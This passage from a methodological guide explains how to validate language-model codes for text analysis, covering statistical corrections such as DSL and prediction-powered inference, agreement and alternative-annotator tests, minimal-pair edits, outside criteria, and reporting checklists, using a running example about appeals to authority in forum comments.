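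Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than others. If the human codes give a *p*-value of 0.06 and the model's codes give 0.04, the two results are nearly the same, but the study counts the model's result as a false difference. The rate of false differences approached 70 percent where the human codes gave a *p*-value close to 0.05. A second team of human coders would also change some of these borderline conclusions. But the models also made errors well away from the threshold. Even when GPT-4o's codes led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41 percent on average.

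### Stable settings that contradict each other

Each combination in this study would probably have shown high self-agreement, but different combinations supported different conclusions.

With the original prompt, the model misses appeals to friends and relatives and reports 27 percent for the science forum and 18 percent for the parenting forum. Suppose a reworded prompt makes it recognize all of those appeals but miss half the appeals to experts and officials. It then reports 16.5 percent for the science forum and 21 percent for the parenting forum. Each prompt gives the same result in every run, but the first produces a higher share for the science forum and the second a higher share for the parenting forum, although the true shares are equal.

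In the data that Baumann and colleagues collected, at least one combination produced a significant difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where the human codes showed none. Of the real differences, 98 percent were hidden by at least one combination, and 68 percent were reversed by at least one. With only the seven best models, it was still possible to create a false difference or hide a real one in about 70 percent of cases.

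These percentages show what a researcher could achieve by picking a convenient setting, not what usually happens. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. If each combination had an independent 5 percent chance of giving a false difference, at least one would do so 99 percent of the time. An honest researcher who picks one reasonable setting faces the lower risks in the table. However, rerunning that setting can't show whether the others would have led to the same conclusion.

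### Correcting a result with a sample of human codes

If human coders check a random sample of the texts, a researcher can estimate the model's errors and correct for them. Egami, Hinck and colleagues developed a method for this, design-based supervised learning (DSL), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). To show why correction is needed, they ran a simulation in which codes were 90 percent accurate. The regression's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time, instead of the expected 95 percent.

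In DSL, the model first codes every text. The researcher then draws a random sample for expert human coders. Some texts can have a higher chance of selection than others, but the researcher must know each text's chance, and none can be zero. In the forum example, human coders might read 200 randomly chosen comments from each forum, so every comment's probability of selection, *π*, is 0.2.

Next, the researcher trains a statistical model on the sample to predict the human code from the language model's code and other information, such as the forum. To keep this prediction from simply memorizing the human codes, the researcher splits the texts into groups and predicts each group's codes from the others. Every text then gets a corrected value:

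corrected value = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the predicted code, *Y* is the human code, and *R* is 1 if the text is in the human-coded sample and 0 if it isn't. The researcher uses the corrected values instead of the model's codes in the final regression.

To see how this removes the false gap, suppose for simplicity that *g* is the language model's own code. A comment keeps that code if it is outside the sample, or if it is in the sample and the human coders agree with the model. If the model answered "no" and the human coders answered "yes", the corrected value is 0 + (1 / 0.2) × (1 − 0) = 5. This value is larger than any valid code for one comment because the comment stands for itself and four similar errors that nobody checked.

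| | Science forum | Parenting forum |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals the model marked in 1,000 comments | 270 | 180 |
| Missed appeals expected in the sample of 200 | 6 | 24 |
| Appeals added by the correction | 6 × 5 = 30 | 24 × 5 = 120 |
| Corrected total | 300 | 300 |

The number of missed appeals in a real sample would vary by chance, and the method's confidence intervals allow for this. DSL requires no assumption about why the model makes errors or whether they are related to the forum, because random selection makes the errors in the sample representative of those in the whole collection. The more accurate the model, the smaller the correction and the more precise the result. Here the standard error of the parenting forum's share would be about 2 percentage points, compared with about 3 from the 200 human codes alone.

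*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to any kind of machine prediction. To estimate a share, its method adds the average error in the human-coded sample to the average of the model's codes. For the parenting forum, that gives 18 + 12 = 30 percent, the same as the simplified version of DSL. In practice, the methods differ mainly in how they use the model's codes. DSL trains a new prediction from those codes and other variables, while *PPI++* (2023), a later version of prediction-powered inference, estimates how much weight to give the model's predictions and relies mostly on the human codes if the predictions are poor. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many human codes a study needs. A researcher who plans a study as if the model's codes were correct will collect too few human codes.

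Corrections can't add information that a small human sample doesn't contain. When Baumann and colleagues applied DSL and a related method, false differences became much rarer, but the share of real differences that the regressions missed or reversed rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model codes without correction. Part of this increase occurred because the uncorrected confidence intervals were too narrow and the corrections widened them.

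They also found that using 1,000 human codes alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that used a model, with an overall risk of about 20 percent. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that a model's codes add precision, because the comparison included datasets in which the human sample made up as much as 70 percent of the texts, leaving the model little to add. A good model would contribute more if people had coded only 1,000 comments out of a million.

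### When the human codes are wrong

DSL and prediction-powered inference both treat the human codes as correct. If those codes contain mistakes, both methods adjust the model's results toward them.

Suppose the human coders on the forum project miss half the appeals to friends and relatives because they too associate authority with titles. They would find appeals in 28.5 percent of the science forum's comments and 24 percent of the parenting forum's. The correction would only shrink the false gap from 9 points to 4.5. A larger human sample would narrow the confidence interval, but around the wrong figure.

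Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated this problem with 50,000 texts, a tenth of them coded by two people who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts. The true slope was 1. Design-based supervised learning using the two coders' majority code underestimated it by at least about 0.4, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in 1,000 repetitions of each of three scenarios. Majority voting failed because it can't remove errors that coders share. The same method still estimated the overall share of positive texts to within a percentage point on average, so an accurate share did not mean that the slope was accurate.

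They found similar results for about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which crowd-workers had coded for personal attacks. They estimated how attacks were related to whether the writer was logged in. A simple text classifier's codes gave a slope that was off by 0.39, and correcting them with the crowd-workers' majority codes reduced the error only to 0.33.

Chew and Williams propose adding a third level of coding. An expert reviews a random subset of the texts that people have coded. The researcher uses the expert's decisions to correct the human codes, then uses the corrected human codes to correct the model's. The expert can review a larger share of the texts on which the coders disagreed, but must also review some on which they agreed, because otherwise nobody would discover the coders' shared mistakes. On the Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the error in the slope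 to 0.01. The target was an estimate from a separate panel of crowd-workers, so the result shows that the correction recovers that panel's view of what counts as an attack, whether or not that view is right.

The expert's decisions can also be wrong, and those errors carry over into the final result. Chew and Williams acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that the expert's rules capture the concept the researchers intended. If some texts have no single correct code, there is no correct total to recover, and the bounds that Nakamura and colleagues propose are a better choice.

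*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method that combines at least three imperfect sets of codes to avoid relying on any one coder. The codes can come from people, language models or other classifiers, and can contain systematic errors. Any such method has to assume something about how the errors in the different sets are related, so three runs of one model would be a poor choice because they share most of their errors.

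## Tests that can show whether the intended concept is measured

A model that codes texts consistently may be applying the intended concept, or its codes may reflect titles, the name of the code or some bias of the model. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only with information that the model's repeated answers don't contain, such as human codes, edited texts or an independently recorded outcome.

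### Comparing the model with people, code by code

In the most common test, at least two trained people independently code a random sample of texts that nobody used while writing the codebook or the prompt. They don't see the model's codes. For each code, the researcher then calculates recall (the share of texts marked by people that the model also marked), precision (the share of texts marked by the model that people also marked) and kappa between the model and each person. Kappa between the human coders provides a baseline. These figures will usually reveal whether the model is consistently applying a category that the coders wouldn't recognize.

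High overall accuracy can hide a code that the model applies badly. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which examined posts and comments about the AI agent OpenClaw, the model's accuracy was between 0.900 and 0.994 for everything it coded. But macro-F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, fell as low as 0.604. These figures may be too favorable, because the researchers had also used the 400 posts and comments in this test to develop the codebook, and the human coders saw the model's labels before entering their own.

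Recall is also less precise than the number of texts suggests, because only the texts that people coded "yes" count toward it. With *n* such texts and a recall of *r*, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

If people find 40 appeals to authority in 200 comments and the model finds 28 of them, recall is 0.70, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.56 or as high as 0.84.

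| Comments coded by people | Appeals among them (20%) | Margin around a recall of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 points |
| 200 | 40 | 14 points |
| 500 | 100 | 9 points |
| 1,600 | 320 | 5 points |

If a code applies to only 5 percent of comments, 200 comments would contain about 10 examples, and the margin of error would be 28 percentage points.

Researchers can find more examples of a rare code by oversampling texts that the model marked, but this distorts the agreement figures unless they weight the texts. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of personalized AI-generated scenarios about policy risks, reports agreement both with and without this kind of selection. On 200 responses, half of them selected using a model's label, the model agreed with one human rater at a kappa of 0.91. On the 100 randomly chosen responses, kappa with the same rater was 0.71, with a confidence interval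 from 0.39 to 0.93. The two human raters agreed with each other at 0.80, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.96. These intervals overlap so much that the model could be as good as a second person or much worse. The rater who agreed more with the model had also adapted the codebook into its prompt, so at least one coder should have had no part in writing the prompt.

Even when a language model agrees with a large sample of independent human codes, it may be relying on surface cues. An easy check is to train a simple classifier that sees only such cues and compare its output with the same human codes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this with four public collections in which labels mark the better of two chatbot answers. Classifiers that used only features such as length and formatting chose the preferred answer 55 to 67 percent of the time, compared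 with 50 percent for guessing. The highest figure was for a collection labeled by human votes. If a cue-only classifier matches the human codes nearly as well as the language model does, the model's agreement with those codes is little evidence that it uses anything more than surface cues.

### The alternative annotator test

A kappa of 0.71 beside a human baseline of 0.80 doesn't settle whether the model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a definite pass mark. At least three people code the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 texts, and the researcher then takes these steps:

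1. Set one coder aside.
2. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining coders who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the coder set aside.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Use a *t*-test to check whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε. The margin allows the cheaper model to be slightly worse.
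5. Repeat this for every coder, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three trained students code 100 comments. When one student is set aside and compared with the model, the two tie on 84 comments, the student does better on 10 and the model does better on 6. Ties count for both, so the student's rate is 0.94 and the model's is 0.90. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.15 for students, and with it the model passes easily (*p* = 0.004). With the 0.10 they suggest for crowd-workers, it fails (*p* = 0.07). They suggest 0.20 for experts, because experts cost the most to hire. The margin therefore reflects how much accuracy a researcher will give up to save money, and a model can pass against experts while being noticeably worse than them.

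The basic test is also too easy for rare codes. Suppose three experts mark the same 10 comments out of 100 as appeals to authority. A model that answers "no" to every comment is worse than each expert on those 10 comments and ties on the other 90. The gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than the expert margin of 0.20, so the model beats all three experts even though it finds no appeals to authority. In real data, people rating summaries for consistency with their source gave the top score 89 percent of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on this criterion because it gave similarly high scores, although its ratings over all four criteria correlated with people's at only 0.12. Researchers coding rare categories should use the weighted version of the test that Calderon and colleagues provide for such cases.

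On nine of the ten datasets tested, at least one of the six models passed, though often only on some aspects of the task. Calderon and colleagues warn that a model can pass because the human coders were careless, so a study should always report how well the coders agreed with each other.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for projects where different people code different texts. The software repeatedly resamples the texts, draws three human codes for each text and replaces one with the model's code. It then compares alpha before and after the replacement. By default, the model passes if the researcher can be confident that it raises disagreement by no more than a tenth. If people agree at an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the model may lower alpha by at most 0.04.

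The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35 percent. Using each model's best result from up to five prompting methods raised the figure to 47 percent, although some of that increase may come from having several chances to pass. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a task about loneliness. On that task, alpha was 0.90 among people and fell to 0.61 when the best model replaced one of them.

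One dataset, on recognizing objects in pictures, had known correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So the test can identify accurate coders when people are mostly right (their average accuracy here was 94 percent).

If a model passes either test, the researcher can rule out that it disagrees with people much more than they disagree with each other. Neither test can detect a mistake that the people share. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect score on their measure if it always gives the majority's answer. So if most coders mistakenly mark every mention of a health ministry, a model that does the same will score best.

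### Error rates in each group

A model can pass these tests and still make more errors on one group of texts than another. The researcher can check this by calculating recall and the false positive rate separately for each group that the study compares. This takes a larger sample than an overall check. Suppose people find 40 appeals in each of the two forums from the earlier example. If the model's recall is 0.90 on the science forum and 0.60 on the parenting forum, the gap is 30 points, give or take 18, so it is probably real. If recall is 0.75 and 0.65, the gap is 10 points, give or take 20, and the researcher can't tell whether recall differs between the forums. About 160 appeals per forum would reduce that margin to 10 points.

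A statistically insignificant gap is therefore weak evidence that the error rates are equal. Reporting the range of plausible gaps and their effect on the results is more useful. If 30 percent of comments on both forums are appeals, each 10-point gap in recall creates a false difference of 3 points in the reported shares.

Small gaps between the model's error rates on the two forums rule out uneven errors as the explanation for the study's main finding. They don't show that the model applies the intended concept, because it may misread both forums equally badly. The human coders may also treat the forums differently, so it helps to hide which forum each comment came from.

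Coders can also belong to different groups. In a simulation by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the views of the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately for each group if a study needs to represent both.

Comparing a model's errors across subgroups also doesn't show what causes them. Pita points out that the study of Rohingya refugees and their hosts found a pattern in the models' errors but did not identify what in the interviews caused it. A researcher has to change the texts to find the cause.

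### Edits that should not change the code

Some changes to a prompt or text should not affect the codes. A researcher can reorder the categories in the codebook, add a line break, fix a typo or reword a comment without changing its meaning, then check whether the codes stay the same. If they don't, the model is responding to something irrelevant.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, check whether models rate consistently across prompts before comparing them with people. Each model rates the same items with the original prompt, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. From all these ratings, they estimate each item's underlying quality and measure how widely quality varies among items that received the same rating. If this spread differs between prompts by more than about 10 percent, they consider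 the model inconsistent.

The results differed between criteria even for the same model. When GPT-4o mini rated summaries, the spread varied by 4 percent for relevance but by 92 percent for consistency with the source. Researchers therefore have to repeat the check for each code.

Passing this check shows that the codes do not depend on the wording or layout tested. But a model that answers "no" to every comment would also pass.

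### Minimal pairs that should change the code

The complementary test uses a small edit that changes whether the concept applies. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of edit to test seven models, most of them small. The models gave graded scores for whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and the researchers chose cutoffs at which each model kept its verdict on at least 90 percent of the irrelevant edits.

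| Edit to the claim | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal style | No | 5.3% |
| Clauses in a different order | No | 8.4% |
| Stronger quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |
| Stated conditions removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 21.0% |

On average, the models kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the relevant ones. The most sensitive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1 percent of the relevant edits. Because relevant edits changed verdicts more often than irrelevant ones did, the concept had some effect on the models' verdicts. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may detect a change but keep its verdict because the scale is too coarse.

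People have to confirm what each edit does. In this study, three annotators compared the versions without knowing which one was edited. Most of the annotators judged that the claim became stronger in only 26 of the 45 edits meant to turn a single observation into a general property. Some edits meant to add only harmless padding inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim. The annotators disagreed so much about two kinds of length edit that the researchers dropped both.

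For appeals to authority, a researcher might write pairs like these and have trained coders check them.

| Original comment | Edited comment | Correct codes |
|---|---|---|
| "My cousin is a nurse and she says the vaccine is useless, so I'm not getting it." | "My cousin is a virologist and she says the vaccine is useless, so I'm not getting it." | yes, yes |
| "The health ministry reported 400 new cases on Tuesday." | "A local blog reported 400 new cases on Tuesday." | no, no |
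| "The health ministry reported 400 new cases on Tuesday." | "There were 400 new cases on Tuesday, because the health ministry says so." | no, yes |
| "Evolutionary biologists agree that whales descend from land mammals, so your pastor is wrong." | "Evolutionary biologists study whales, and your pastor is wrong." | yes, no |

A model that marks every mention of an official body will code the second pair as "yes, no" and the third as "yes, yes". Ordinary comments rarely show so clearly which concept a model is coding, because mentions of official bodies and appeals to authority often occur together.

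If a model gets nearly all such pairs right, the researcher can reject the explanation that it relies on the cues the researcher varied. It may still rely on a cue that nobody thought to vary. Edited sentences can also be clearer than real comments, so a model that codes them correctly may still miscode a long, rambling post.

### Related and unrelated measures

A researcher can also look for undesirable cues without editing the texts, by correlating the model's codes with other measures. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation with a different measure of the same concept. Discriminant evidence is a correlation with measures of other concepts that is weak, or at least no stronger than theory predicts. The measures should work in different ways, since two language models may agree because they share a misreading. For appeals to authority, a researcher could ask a sample of commenters what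 convinced them and compare their answers with the model's codes.

Suppose a study finds these correlations.

| | With human codes | With the number of titles and official bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Model's codes | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Human codes | | 0.40 |

The human codes are somewhat related to mentions of titles and official bodies, as expected. The model's codes are related to these mentions twice as strongly, and more strongly than they are to the human codes. This suggests that the model relies heavily on mentions of authorities. Its codes still correlate with the human codes at about 0.42 after controlling for those mentions, so it probably also picks up something else.

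The most useful comparisons are with concepts that coders easily confuse with the intended one. Pita gives the example of stance, which is whether a text is for or against something. A person can oppose a policy in cheerful language. Research that Pita cites found that a more accurate sentiment classifier was no better at detecting stance. If a model's stance codes correlate with sentiment much more strongly than human stance codes do, the model may be measuring sentiment instead of stance.

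Care and loyalty are also easy to confuse. A researcher could collect comments that condemn disloyalty but express no concern about harm and check how often the model codes them as care. This test works whether or not the prompt splits the concept into separate clauses.

Correlations can rule out the rival concepts that the researcher measured. They are less informative when a rival is hard to measure or when theory predicts that it is closely related to the intended concept.

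### Predicting an outside criterion

The strongest test compares the model's coding with something that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the texts. In the speed-dating study, the couples' decisions to exchange contact details showed that GPT-4 and the human judges had relied on some of the same misleading cues.

Psychological assessment often provides outside criteria, because assessors code what a person says to learn about that person. *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment* (Pimentel and Meyer, 2026) presents a framework for validating language-model coders and applies it to one code from the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. The code, Morbid Content, marks responses in which something is dead, damaged or gloomy, such as "a squashed bug" or "a torn coat".

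To see what each result would contribute in a favorable case, suppose that a model's Morbid Content codes agree at 0.98 when it repeats the coding, that they agree with trained assessors' codes at a kappa of about 0.7, and that its count of morbid responses correlates with a depression questionnaire at 0.30, the same as the assessors' count.

The 0.98 is evidence of stability only. The model would get the same figure if it marked every response that contained the word "dead".

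The kappa of 0.7 supports validity indirectly. The model and the assessors mostly mark the same responses, so the evidence that the assessors' coding is valid partly carries over to the model's coding. The kappa doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

The matching correlation of 0.30 supports validity most directly, because the questionnaire scores don't depend on how anyone coded the inkblot responses. If the model's disagreements with the assessors were mostly random mistakes, they would tend to weaken the correlation between its codes and depression. The matching figures suggest that the disagreements did little harm, at least for this purpose.

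But the matching correlations would not be enough by themselves. Two measures that each correlate at 0.30 with a third can correlate with each other at anything from −0.82 to 1, so the model and the assessors might be detecting different signs of depression. The kappa makes this less likely. The estimates may also be imprecise, since with 100 people the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.30 runs from 0.11 to 0.47, though comparing two coders on the same people is usually more precise than this suggests. Finally, people who say more have more chances to say something morbid, so the researcher should check that the correlation remains after controlling for the number of responses.

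Many text-coding projects have no such criterion. No later event shows, for example, whether a comment was an appeal to authority. A researcher can still test a prediction from theory, such as the earlier one about vaccines and football, but a failed prediction may mean that the theory is wrong rather than the codes.

### Reconstructing passages without human codes

Hansen proposed in 2026 to validate codes without human labels, which are expensive, by testing whether the codes help to reconstruct the passages. Codes that contain information about a passage should make it easier to reconstruct, while arbitrary codes should not help.

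Asking a model to reconstruct a passage from its code alone could rule out the possibility that its codes are consistent but uninformative, as they would be if it gave every passage the same code. However, a model may reconstruct a passage closely even when it misunderstands the code. Suppose it codes "The health ministry reported 400 new cases on Tuesday" as an appeal to authority. If the same model then receives only the code, it may write a sentence in which an official body announces some figures. The reconstruction would be close to the original because the model misunderstood "appeal to authority" in the same way both times.

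A stricter version would give the codes to trained coders and have them pick the matching passage from several candidates. Someone who knows the codebook would look for a passage where the writer relies on another person's standing, and would reject the ministry's announcement. This would test whether the codes have their intended meaning, but would again require human judgment.

### Published guidance

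Current recommendations all call for researchers to test a model on their own task, but they cover different parts of the problem. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) compared six openly available models on four political science tasks and found that no model or prompt style was best in every case. On one task, telling Llama 3.1 to act as an expert lowered its F1 from 0.57 to 0.23, while telling it instead to reason step by step raised its F1 to 0.64.

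Because such effects are hard to predict, researchers are likely to try several prompts, and the best result will be partly luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true recall of 0.70 and the researcher tests each on 40 appeals. If chance affects each prompt separately, the best one will appear to have a recall of about 0.81. McLaren and colleagues therefore advise researchers who revise their prompts to compare them on one sample and report the final result on another, unused sample. Alternatively, researchers can give the model the same codebook as the human coders and leave it unchanged.

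The table compares the items that three papers ask researchers to report or do.

| Item | McLaren and colleagues | Calderon and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt and settings | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement among human coders | No | Yes | Yes, with an interval |
| How people produced the reference codes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Performance of a cue-only classifier | No | No | Yes |
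| Edits that should and should not change the code | No | No | Yes |
| Error rates in each group | No | No | No |
| Outside criteria | No | No | No |

McLaren and colleagues' reporting list mainly covers computing costs and the details needed to reproduce the coding, although their workflow also requires a comparison with human codes. A study could report all seven items without giving any evidence of validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) provides a dataset that describes published papers' design and validation on 33 dimensions, including which aspects of construct validity they address.

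A study that uses a model's codes should report:

- the definition of the intended concept, the full codebook and prompt, the model's version and its settings
- how the researchers chose the validation texts, how many examples of each code they contain, and whether anyone used them to revise the prompt
- who the human coders were, how they trained, whether they could see the model's codes, and how well they agreed with each other
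- recall, precision and kappa for each code, with confidence intervals
- error rates for each group that the study compares
- how the model responded to edits that should change the code and edits that should not
- correlations with related measures, likely rival concepts and, if possible, an outside criterion
- self-agreement, described as stability, with the number of runs
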